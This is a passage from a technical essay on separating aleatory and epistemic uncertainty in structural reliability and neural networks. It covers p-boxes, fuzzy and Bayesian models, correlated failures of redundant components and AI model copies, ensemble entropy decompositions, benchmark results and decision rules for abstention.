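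For an existing structure, the upper bound may be all an engineer needs. Li and colleagues say that relying on it alone in design can be overly conservative, and they consider this interval too wide for a meaningful analysis. The interval does not show which values inside it are more plausible. People may also mistake its upper end for the worst possible case, when it is only the worst case within the ranges that someone entered.

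### Fuzzy probabilities

A fuzzy model replaces each hard range with degrees of membership between 0 and 1. In the example, the mean resistance has membership 1 at 50, falling linearly to 0 at 45 and 55. The values with membership of at least 0.5 form the narrower interval from 47.5 to 52.5. The analyst picks several such levels, calculates the p-box bounds at each, and gets a nested set of intervals for the failure probability.

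The nesting shows how much the answer would improve if the ranges were smaller. At level 0, the highest possible failure probability is about 590 times the lowest. At level 0.5, where every range is half as wide, the interval runs from 0.00047 to 0.0102, so the highest is about 22 times the lowest. Li and colleagues use this pattern to judge whether more data are worth collecting. If the interval shrinks quickly, as it does here, that is a reason to collect more. If the upper bound barely moves, someone who cares only about that bound has little reason to do so. If neither bound moves, the uncertainty model may have left something out.

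The nested intervals don't measure how often the true value falls inside them, because a membership of 0.5 is not a probability of one half and the triangular shape is used for convenience. The calculation also shrinks every range towards a centre that the analyst chose beforehand. It therefore shows what would happen if new data confirmed the original best guess, which real data may not do.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

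A hierarchical model puts a probability distribution on θ. One layer describes how loads and resistances vary for a given θ, and another, the prior f(θ), describes what the analyst believes about θ. The failure probability then has a distribution of its own, with an average

$$\bar P = \int P(\theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The analyst can sample the whole distribution of the failure probability by drawing many values of θ and estimating a failure probability for each one. Chabridon describes an alternative that needs less computation because it draws θ and X together in a single loop, but it gives only the average failure probability.

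Li and colleagues gave each of the four parameters a lognormal prior with a standard deviation equal to 20% of its mean. The average failure probability was 0.0221, about eight times the 0.00267 calculated from the central values. The average is higher because unfavourable parameter values raise a small probability by much more than favourable ones can lower it. The 95% interval was 0.00000002 to 0.162, with an upper end nearly six times the "worst case" from the p-box. The methods are compatible, and their results differ because this prior gives the mean resistance a standard deviation of 10, which puts much of its probability outside the p-box's range of 45 to 55.

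Nobody observes a prior, and the average can depend heavily on it. Suppose only the mean resistance is uncertain, with a normal prior centred on 50. The average failure probability is 0.0058 if the prior's standard deviation is 5, and 0.0206 if it is 10. Chabridon measures this dependence by differentiating the average with respect to each number ξ that defines the prior:

$$\frac{\partial \bar P}{\partial \xi} = E\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le 0\}\;\frac{\partial \ln f(\theta\mid\xi)}{\partial \xi}\right].$$

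Here **1** is again the indicator of failure. If the range of the prior does not depend on ξ, the analyst can estimate this derivative from the samples already used for the average, without running the model again.

Unlike the interval and fuzzy models, a hierarchical model has a built-in rule for learning from data D, which is Bayes' theorem:

$$f(\theta\mid D) \;\propto\; L(D\mid\theta)\, f(\theta),$$

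where the likelihood L measures how well θ accounts for the data. Li and colleagues updated their prior with five measured pairs of resistance and load. The coefficient of variation of the failure probability, its standard deviation divided by its average, fell from 2.17 to 0.81, which they describe as a 63% reduction in relative epistemic uncertainty.

They also write that the credibility intervals became narrower, which is true only in relative terms. The 95% interval widened from 0.16 to 0.23, and after the update it ran from 0.0037 to 0.236. The measured loads averaged 31, far above the expected 20, and the measured resistances averaged 43.6 instead of 50, so the data made failure look much more likely. The spread shrank only relative to this larger probability, so someone who read just the coefficient of variation would mistake the update for good news.

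### The strip footing

Li and colleagues then applied all three models to a standard problem in foundation engineering, a strip footing 10 metres wide and on average 1 metre deep. Its capacity depends on the soil's weight per volume, its cohesion (how well it holds together without pressure) and its friction angle, which determines how much strength it gains under pressure. The footing fails if its capacity is below the design pressure, set at half the capacity calculated from average soil properties. The results were:

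| Analysis | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.039 |
| Parametric p-box | 0.0028 to 0.224 |
| Fuzzy model, membership 1 | 0.039 |
| Fuzzy model, membership 0 | 0.0029 to 0.223 |
| Hierarchical model, before data (95%) | 0.0074 to 0.159, average 0.053 |
| Hierarchical model, after five measurements (95%) | 0.107 to 0.547 |

A conventional safety factor of 2 allows a failure probability of 4% even if every soil distribution is known exactly. The fuzzy intervals shrank quickly as membership rose, and Li and colleagues concluded that more data could greatly reduce the uncertainty. Their sensitivity analysis covered all the parameters together and did not rank them. They recommended separate sensitivity indices for ranking, but noted that there were not yet tools to do this for fuzzy failure probabilities.

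The capacity formula gives a rough ranking of how much the uncertainty in each soil property matters for the footing. Under the ranges assigned to the friction angle's distribution, its mean can vary from about 27 to 33 degrees. With everything else at average values, the calculated capacity is 32% lower at the bottom of that range and 49% higher at the top. The range for the soil's mean weight changes the capacity by only 4% either way, and the range for mean cohesion by 2%. An engineer with a small budget for soil tests should therefore spend most of it on the friction angle.

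The measurements cut the coefficient of variation from 0.75 to 0.38, but the 95% interval nearly tripled in width and moved far upwards. Its lower end is more than twice the failure probability calculated from chance alone, and its upper end is more than twice the p-box's upper bound. The fuzzy analysis correctly indicated that data would matter, but its intervals narrowed towards 0.039, which now lies well outside the 95% interval.

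Whether to believe the update depends on where the measurements came from. The measured unit weight averaged 14.7 kilonewtons per cubic metre, compared with 20 in the prior, and the friction angles varied about twice as much as assumed. The data come from a study of municipal solid waste, according to the reference list in Li, Valdebenito and colleagues' *A practical framework for failure probability assessment under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*. They are adequate for demonstrating the method, but an engineer building on ordinary soil would have no reason to use them. Bayesian updating assumes that the data are relevant, and this assumption is also easy to violate when updating a model's failure probability with test cases from a different population of users.

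### Redundant components that share an unknown

Engineers often install two components where one would do, so that the system fails only if both fail. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that ignorance can make the two failures dependent, and that an analyst who misclassifies the uncertainty may overlook this dependence.

Suppose a component's failure probability p is 0.001 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.1, perhaps because one production run in ten is defective. The average is 0.0109. Two components from the same run share the same unknown p. If their failures are otherwise independent, they fail together with probability

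$$E[p^2] = 0.9\,(0.001)^2 + 0.1\,(0.1)^2 = 0.0010 .$$

Squaring the average gives 0.00012, which is too low by a factor of more than eight. The gap is the variance of p, because

$$E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The first component's failure is evidence that the run is defective. It raises the probability of a defective run from 0.1 to 0.92, and so raises the second component's failure probability from 0.011 to 0.092.

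Adding more components from the same run makes the error worse. Three from the same run all fail with probability 0.0001, while cubing the average gives 0.0000013, which is 77 times too low. Two components from different, independently made runs would both fail with probability 0.00012, so buying from two runs would make the two-component estimate correct.

Squaring the average of p understates the probability that two components both fail by a factor of one plus the squared coefficient of variation of p. In the load and resistance example before the update, that coefficient is 2.17, so two structures with the same unknown parameters but independent loads and resistances fail together about 5.7 times as often as the squared average would give.

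One event, such as a flood or a power cut, can also disable several components at once, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. The alpha-factor model describes these failures using alpha-factors, the shares of failure events that involve one component, two components and so on. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports that analysts usually put a single prior on these shares, and replaces it with a range of priors. Another parameter controls how quickly observed failures override the priors.

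If the dependence between component failures is completely unknown, redundancy may guarantee very little. Two components that each fail with probability 0.0109 fail together with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.0109. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) gives the example of a pressure tank whose failure probability must be at most 0.0001. With p-boxes for the components and a mixture of dependence assumptions, the probability that the tank met this requirement was at least 0.88. Without any assumptions about dependence, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

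The same arithmetic applies to several copies of one AI model that check each other's work. The copies have the same weights, so a gap in the training data affects them all. If the model always picks its most probable output and the copies receive identical inputs, they will make essentially the same mistakes, and a second copy adds almost no protection. Random sampling makes some errors independent, but the copies still share the underlying probability of error. With the invented figures from the component example, a majority vote of three copies is wrong with probability 0.0028 (if two wrong copies always agree on the same wrong answer), whereas a calculation from the average error probability gives 0.00035.

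Whether the shared p reflects chance or ignorance makes a large difference over many tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and each copy fails on hard tasks with probability 0.1 and on the others with probability 0.001. In 10,000 tasks, two copies will fail together about ten times. Now suppose p is the same for every task but unknown, with a one-in-ten probability of being 0.1 and otherwise 0.001. The expected number of joint failures is still about ten, but the actual number will be close to either 0 or 100.

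Testing can resolve only the second case. If the model completes 100 independent trials without an error, the probability that p is 0.1 falls from 10% to about 3 in a million, and the estimated probability of a joint failure falls from 0.0010 to about 0.000001. Where tasks differ in difficulty, more trials would not change the joint failure rate of 0.0010. A different kind of checker could lower that rate, as long as it does not tend to fail on the same tasks.

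### When a single average is enough

*The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* describes the view of many Bayesians that a single probability distribution can represent any uncertainty, whatever its origin, and objects that this blurs the difference between natural variability and missing information. Hickey and Langley (2022), in *Alternative metrics for design decisions*, propose measures for design that keep the two separate.

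The Bayesian argument is strong for a single decision. If a failure costs C and the decision-maker wants to minimise expected cost, the expected cost of failure is

$$E[C\,P(\theta)] = C\,\bar P ,$$

so only the average matters. The panel in the National Academies Press chapter illustrates this with a coin. Before the flip the uncertainty is aleatory, and afterwards, while the coin is still covered, it is epistemic. A rational person would accept the same bets at both moments.

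Redundancy doesn't refute the argument either. A careful Bayesian calculates the probability that both components fail for each possible p and then averages, which gives the correct 0.0010. The mistake is to average p first and then treat the components as independent. A single number is enough at the end of the calculation, but the ignorance about p has to stay separate until then.

The panel adds that decisions should rest entirely on the mean hazard if that mean can be expected to stay constant over the life of the project, for instance because little new information is likely to arrive. Otherwise, a decision-maker should consider how the mean may change. If it later rises above a legal limit, the owner may have to pay for an expensive retrofit, while an equal fall would bring only a modest gain.

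This could happen with the steel batch. Its average failure probability of 0.00267 would meet a limit of 0.01, but there is a 6% chance that thorough testing will show the batch's failure probability to be above that limit. The owner can use the average if they will never learn more about the batch, but if they expect such tests after construction, they have a reason to build more strongly now or to test first.

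The average can also mislead when one decision covers many uses. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, contrast reading a failure probability as the observable failure frequency in a group of similar structures with reading it as a decision-maker's degree of belief. The average of 0.0109 is a reasonable degree of belief about one component, but components from a single run will fail at a rate of either 0.001 or 0.1. Similarly, a company that installs the same AI model in 10,000 places, and could handle ten joint failures but not a hundred, needs to know the 10% probability of the bad case as well as the average.

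## Estimating the two kinds of uncertainty in neural networks

A structural engineer who is unsure of two means and two standard deviations can put a probability distribution on each of them and update it with test results. A neural network can have millions of weights, and doing this exactly with Bayes' theorem would take far too much computation. Researchers approximate the result by comparing several networks, or several versions of one network, that fit the training data about equally well. They count the randomness within each network's prediction as aleatoric uncertainty and the differences between the networks' predictions as epistemic uncertainty.

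### A network that predicts its own noise

An ordinary regression network outputs one number for each input. A noise-variance network outputs two, a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for the outcomes around it. Training minimises the average over all examples of

$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x).$$

A larger variance reduces the first term, which penalizes errors, but increases the second. For a group of similar inputs, the best variance equals the average squared error, so the network can learn where outcomes are noisy without anyone labelling the noise.

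In 2017 Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal used networks of this sort in computer vision and helped popularize the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep learning. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes their classifier, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty from a predicted variance. It estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout, by running the same network many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off.

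The predicted variance measures noise correctly only if the prediction is right on average. Suppose outcomes for some group of inputs have a variance of 4, but the network predicts 3 below their mean. The average squared error is then 4 + 3² = 13, which is also the predicted variance that minimises the loss. More than two thirds of this "aleatoric" uncertainty would disappear if the network fitted the data better.

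### Ensembles and the entropy formula

An ensemble uses separately trained networks instead of dropout. The networks have the same design and training data but different seeds. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library of uncertainty methods, uses ten networks in its benchmark.

If each of M members predicts a mean and a variance, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

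If two ensemble members predict 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 4, the average noise variance is 4. The variance between their predictions is also 4, so the total variance is 8.

For classification, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Let p̄ be the average of the members' probabilities. Then

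$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The last term, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. If one member were right and each were equally likely to be the one, I would be the average amount that someone learned about the answer by finding out which member it was. With two members and a yes-or-no question, the formula gives:

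| Probability of yes, member 1 | Probability of yes, member 2 | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in each of the first three rows, so one network that always output the average could not distinguish them.

Variance can also be used to split the uncertainty in classification, as Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) do in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. For each class, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of p. In the third row, these are 0.09 and 0.16.

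The choice between entropy and variance can depend on the decision being made. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action under their current beliefs. This uncertainty is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a single guess, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

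### A guess at what infinite data would leave

Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different things. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the average entropy in the formula, and the entropy that a model's predictions would still have after unlimited training data. "Epistemic" has meant uncertainty about the weights, the mutual information, and the drop in entropy that unlimited data would bring. Quantities with the same name can differ a great deal. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions, so someone can be very unsure of a network's weights and still be sure of its output.

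Their more damaging point is that the formula only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads equally plausible. The average prediction is 50%, so the total uncertainty is one bit. The average entropy across the possible coins is 0.72 bits, and the formula counts the remaining 0.28 bits as epistemic.

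Unlimited tosses will remove the whole bit of uncertainty if the coin has two heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The formula gives 0.28 bits in both cases because it averages the reduction over all the coins that the analyst considers possible. This average is a sensible guess before the first toss, but it can be far from the actual reduction for the coin being tossed.

In experiments with simple models, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the error shrank as the number of observations rose from 1 to 1,000. The estimate is therefore least accurate when data are scarce, which is when people most want to know how much additional data would help. They add that results from some earlier experiments suggest it would have been more accurate to assume that unlimited data would remove all the uncertainty. Even so, the mutual information can be useful for choosing the next example to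 label. They explain this by showing that, in their experiments, it predicted how much one more observation would reveal about the parameters better than it predicted the long-run drop in entropy.

Grünefeld and colleagues raise an objection from earlier work, that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. In the coin example, the analyst who knows nothing has 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while two networks that are certain of opposite answers have 1 bit. They prefer the variance version, which they say avoids this flaw. But if complete ignorance means that all probabilities are equally plausible, the variance has the same problem, since it is 0.083 for the ignorant analyst and 0.25 for the two opposed networks.

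### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this description can contradict the mutual information.

Young's construction is like a machine with two buttons. Each press of the first button lights a red or a green lamp with equal probability. The second button always lights the same lamp, chosen by a coin toss at the factory. The training data include only presses of the first button, and the model has to predict what the second will do.

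Let J be the result of the factory's coin toss and Y the colour that the second button produces. The first button's results are independent of J, so a million of them reveal no more about J than an empty dataset does. For a training set D of any size,

$$I(J;Y\mid D) = \log 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(Y\mid J, D) = 0 .$$

Young uses natural logarithms, so log 2 is one bit. All the uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, since anyone who knew J would know the colour. But if epistemic uncertainty is what more data would explain away, none of this uncertainty qualifies, because further data from the same source never reduce it, even though one press of the second button would remove it completely.

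Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where new data can come from, and so splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. An engineer cannot tell from a single epistemic score which kind of data to collect.

Having a few relevant examples in the data, rather than none, changes very little. Suppose the second button lights its usual lamp only 90% of the time. A well-informed analyst would consider two possibilities, a 90% and a 10% probability of red, as in the third row of the table, with 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If one training example in a million comes from the second button, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of this uncertainty remains after 780,000 training examples. Deliberately pressing the second button ten times would reduce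 it to below 0.01 bits.

New data can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Let Y now be a fair coin toss independent of J, so knowing J would not help predict it. If a sensor then shows whether J and Y match, anyone who learned J would also know Y. The uncertainty about Y is still one bit, but all of it is now epistemic.

Most practitioners would probably reply that by "reducible" they mean reducible by some kind of data, not necessarily by more of the same kind. Young accepts that this answers the paradox, but points out that researchers commonly use the narrower meaning, for example when they check an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already asked what "reducible" means, and noted that measuring an additional feature can separate two classes that otherwise overlap. The engineers' rule, which calls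 an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, also handles the second button. Young's proof therefore refutes a careless definition of the two kinds of uncertainty, but not the distinction between them.

### When disagreement reflects the training procedure

Young's results on ensembles are more serious for anyone who uses these scores. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version of the problem in which the second button is right 90% of the time. The training covered the whole range of possible machines, half of which favour red. When nobody has pressed a new machine's second button, predicting 50% red therefore minimises expected loss, and every well-trained network converges on that prediction.

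Once they all predict 50%, their disagreement disappears. In Young's experiment, it fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.53. The formula then classified the whole bit as aleatoric, as in the first row of the table, although the third row describes the problem correctly. A calibration check would not detect this error, because half of all such machines favour red.

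Disagreement can also be too large. Suppose each member is a linear model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, trained on a single example with input (1, 0) and outcome 3. Training sets w₁ to 3 in every member but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because the example contains no information about it. For the input (0, 1), each member therefore predicts its starting value of w₂. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights quadruples the variance between these predictions, even though knowledge of the problem hasn't changed.

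Young proves this for linear models with more weights than training examples. In a test with 60 weights and 20 examples, the variance of 256-member ensembles matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. The ensemble variance equals the correct Bayesian variance only if the starting weights have the same spread as the analyst's prior for the true weights.

Most ensembles in use fall between these two cases, and the theorems do not determine how large their errors are. An ensemble whose members share one training set also misses the variation that would come from training on a different sample. That variation was large for the chemistry classifiers trained on different bootstrap samples.

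### Do the two estimates separate in practice?

Mucsányi and colleagues tested 19 uncertainty methods, 18 of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula applies to them. For each of these, they calculated the rank correlation between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates. This correlation is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

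The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller photographs, they were at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that no existing method separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the unavoidable part is at most 0.45, the correlation between human annotators' disagreement and the models' epistemic uncertainty. But errors in either measurement would lower that figure. For nearly all the methods, even the best score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement, although the test was meant to measure such ambiguity. The true unavoidable correlation could therefore be well above 0.45.

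*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty more directly, using CIFAR-10 images each labelled by about fifty people. It treated the spread of these labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and a model's excess loss over the best possible prediction as its true epistemic uncertainty. The two correlated at 0.87, so a correlation of 0.93 between a method's estimates of them is weak evidence that the method fails on this dataset. The high correlation may mean that models make most of their avoidable errors on ambiguous images.

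This answers the correlation argument but doesn't show that the methods work. Paplhám and colleagues tested whether having both estimates helps to decide which inputs a model should decline, using two datasets where the true quantities clearly differed. They scored each method by its distance from the best possible selection, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. For the typical method, the best weighted combination of the two estimates reduced this distance by only 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, compared with the better single estimate. The combined estimates still had distances of 0.40 and 0.28.

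A low correlation doesn't prove much either, since random numbers are uncorrelated with everything. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's entropy and a score for how far an image is from the training images, and they consider such pairs promising. The distance score was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity, and it lost its advantage when the severity changed.

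Testing the accuracy of uncertainty estimates directly requires knowing the true uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known distributions, so they could calculate the true uncertainty at every point. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric estimates and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic ones.

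In these regression-only tests, ordinary ensembles did not mix the two kinds of uncertainty too strongly. Their estimates of the two correlated at 0.36, below the 0.42 correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible functions. The paper, which Mucsányi co-wrote, concludes that the problem is less severe by this measure than his earlier benchmark suggested. The main weakness is inaccurate epistemic estimates, since even the best method ranks inputs only roughly by epistemic uncertainty.

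### Recent claims of useful separation

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) obtains the two estimates from different parts of a model. The model predicts concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predicts the overall rating from them. Five small predictors each make a prediction for every concept, and the variance between their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on how often human annotators disagreed, estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

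On restaurant reviews, this aleatoric score correlated at 0.785 with the share of annotators who could not judge a concept. The best competing method reached 0.356, as did the new system without its separate output. The improvement is large, but it comes from training on data on human disagreement, which the competing methods did not have. The result shows that a model can learn to predict when people will find a text ambiguous.

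The epistemic score did less well. Its correlation with the model's errors was about 0.3 on the reviews and at most 0.10 on a dataset of emotions. Mukherjee and colleagues propose automating the cases where both scores are low and sending those with a low epistemic but high aleatoric score to a person. Yet the model was wrong on 21% of the reviews they would automate and only 14% of those they would send to a person. Annotators may legitimately disagree about the second group, but an operator who wanted few errors would do better to automate that group than the first.

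*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) explicitly trains the epistemic score on the model's errors and the aleatoric score on annotators' disagreement. On 886 examples from the same collection of reviews, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.05, so they clearly carry different information. It is less clear whether the epistemic score measures ignorance, because a model also makes errors when the outcome is random.

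*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) tested the standard entropy formula on an ensemble of five networks that recognise facial expressions. Ten people had labelled each face. The aim was to reject corrupted images, which the networks can't classify reliably, but keep clear photographs of ambiguous expressions.

Both scores tended to rise with human disagreement and with image corruption. The correlation with human disagreement was 0.657 for the aleatoric score and 0.586 for the epistemic score. To test corruption detection, Inoshita and Ueno measured how often a corrupted image scored higher than a clean one, which would happen half the time by chance. The average was 59.9% for the epistemic score and 58.7% for the aleatoric score.

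The paper's main claim is that when both methods rejected 70% of the corrupted images, the epistemic score kept 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a single network's confidence did (18.0% against 9.8%). Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces, so both methods did worse than chance. The epistemic score tended to be higher for ambiguous faces than for corrupted images, which is the opposite of what the routing rule needs. It did better on 176 images that contained no face, where it scored 75.4% against the 50% expected by chance.

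### The term that the formula leaves out

The entropy formula uses only the model's own probabilities. In the last row of the table, two members both give a 90% probability of yes, and the formula gives the same result whether the true probability is 90% or 10%.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the formula from a larger one that includes the truth. They start from a quantity that they call subjective risk. It is high when a model gives a lot of probability to outcomes that are in fact unlikely. If p is the true distribution, its average over the members splits into

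$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2 p(y) = \underbrace{K(\bar p\,\|\,p)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} ,$$

where K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. If both members give 90% to an answer whose true probability is 10%, the epistemic term is 0, the aleatoric term is 0.47 bits and the bias is 2.54 bits. Nearly all the trouble is in the one term that the usual formula omits.

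Changing the loss function in the same derivation produces many of the other uncertainty measures in the literature, including the variance. This explains why these measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. The result is theoretical, and practitioners still cannot use it to measure the missing bias term, because calculating that term requires knowing the true probabilities.

Wizgall and colleagues could calculate a similar term because they generated the outcomes themselves. Under squared loss, their true epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data, plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those functions. All the methods they tested tracked the spread better than they tracked the sum. An inflexible network can therefore give a badly wrong prediction a low epistemic score.

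### What a low epistemic score allows an analyst to infer

A low epistemic score from an ensemble means that its members make nearly the same prediction for an input. This can happen because the training data determine the answer, because the members were all trained on data with the same gap, or because training led them all to the same compromise, as with the two-button machine. The score alone can't distinguish between these causes.

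The epistemic score also doesn't measure how likely the model is to be wrong. If both ensemble members correctly give 50% to each of two answers, the score is zero, but the model will still be wrong half the time.

The facial expression networks were right about 86% of the time on their own test set and about 71% of the time on a second collection of faces, so their error rate roughly doubled. Yet the epistemic score was higher for a new face than for an old one only 53.8% of the time. Inoshita and Ueno describe this as desirable selectivity, because the new images were not very different from the old ones, but it also means that someone responsible for the error rate would have had little warning of the extra errors.

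When two classifiers assign different labels to an input with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The pairs of chemistry classifiers that disagreed on 16.1% of molecules must therefore have had an average error rate of at least 8%. Agreement does not put an upper limit on the error rate, since two classifiers can agree on every molecule and be wrong about all of them.

An analyst who wants to rely on low scores has to check them against known answers. If the model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen low-score cases, its error rate on such cases is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound depends only on the 300 correct answers, so it would hold for any rule used to select the cases. The bound applies only to inputs from the same source, so the analyst would have to repeat the check before using the model on a second collection of faces.

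## Deciding when to act, abstain or collect data

An error rate of 1% is excellent for sorting holiday photographs and could be far too high for prescribing drugs. Turning a predictive distribution into a decision also requires a loss ℓ(a, z), the cost of taking action a when the truth turns out to be z. The usual rule, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* takes as its starting point, is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss under one's current beliefs p(z):

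$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_{p(z)}[\ell(a,z)] .$$

The best action may differ from the one that would be best if the most probable outcome were certain. Suppose a patient has a 10% probability of infection, and the loss is 100 for missing an infection, 5 for treating a healthy person and 0 for a correct decision. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 and treatment has one of 4.5, so the doctor should treat the patient even though the patient is probably healthy.

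### When to abstain

Abstaining is one more action with a cost of its own. Take a model that reads handwritten totals on invoices. A wrong total costs C, and passing the invoice to a clerk costs c. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the company should pass the invoice on when

$$(1-p)\,C > c .$$

With C = £50 and c = £2, the break-even error probability is 4%. For three invoices with error probabilities of 1%, 5% and 40%, accepting the model's answers costs £0.50, £2.50 and £20 on average. Accepting the first and passing on the other two costs an average of £4.50 in total, compared with £23 for accepting all three and £6 for passing on all three.

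This assumes that the clerk never makes a mistake. If the clerk misreads 1% of invoices, the average cost of passing one on rises to £2.50 and the break-even point to 5%.

### Why the source of the uncertainty matters

In a single forced choice, only the total probability of error matters. If that probability is 40%, the average cost is £20 whether the ink is smeared or the model has never seen a seven with a bar through it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this, but point out that people can often decline to decide, delay the decision or try to reduce their uncertainty.

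The abstention rule also uses only the total probability, but the source of the uncertainty still matters because it affects what happens after the model refuses. A clerk who knows barred sevens will read that invoice correctly 99% of the time, so passing it on costs £2.50. If the clerk misreads smeared ink as often as the model does, passing it on costs £22, which is more than the cost of accepting the model's answer. The company would do better to ask the supplier.

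The two kinds of uncertainty also respond differently to repeated measurement. Suppose a robot aims to stop 10 cm from a wall, and its distance sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 cm. With one reading, the robot hits the wall with probability 0.6%. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the standard deviation and cuts that probability to about 3 in 10 million. If the 4 cm is instead the standard deviation of an unknown offset that is the same in every reading, averaging does not reduce the error, but one comparison with an accurate tape measure is enough to correct it.

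The remedy therefore has to fit the cause:

| Cause of the uncertainty | What helps | What helps little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| The training data lack some kind of case | Labelled examples of that kind | More data from the old source |
| The sensor is noisy | A better sensor, repeated readings or a wider safety margin | More training examples from the same sensor |
| The input leaves out something relevant | Measuring it | More cases without it |
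| The question has several meanings | Asking which one the user intends | More knowledge of the subject |

Young's two-button machine belongs in the first row, and the overlapping classes that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe belong in the third. Widening the robot's margin to 15 cm would reduce the probability of a collision to about 1 in 11,000 without changing the sensor.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, contains a real example of the last row. A program wrote thousands of questions for the test and corrected the ambiguous ones. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases did, so even a perfectly informed lawyer would have had to guess. The revised question specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

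### What more information is worth

Before paying for data, a decision-maker can estimate how much it would improve the decision. The expected value of sample information is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the average expected loss of the best action after seeing the data D:

$$V = \min_a E[\ell(a,z)] \;-\; E_D\Big[\min_a E[\ell(a,z)\mid D]\Big] .$$

Data are worth collecting if V, their expected value for the decision, exceeds their cost. V is never negative for someone who updates by Bayes' theorem, because that person can always ignore the data. A particular result can still leave the person more uncertain than before.

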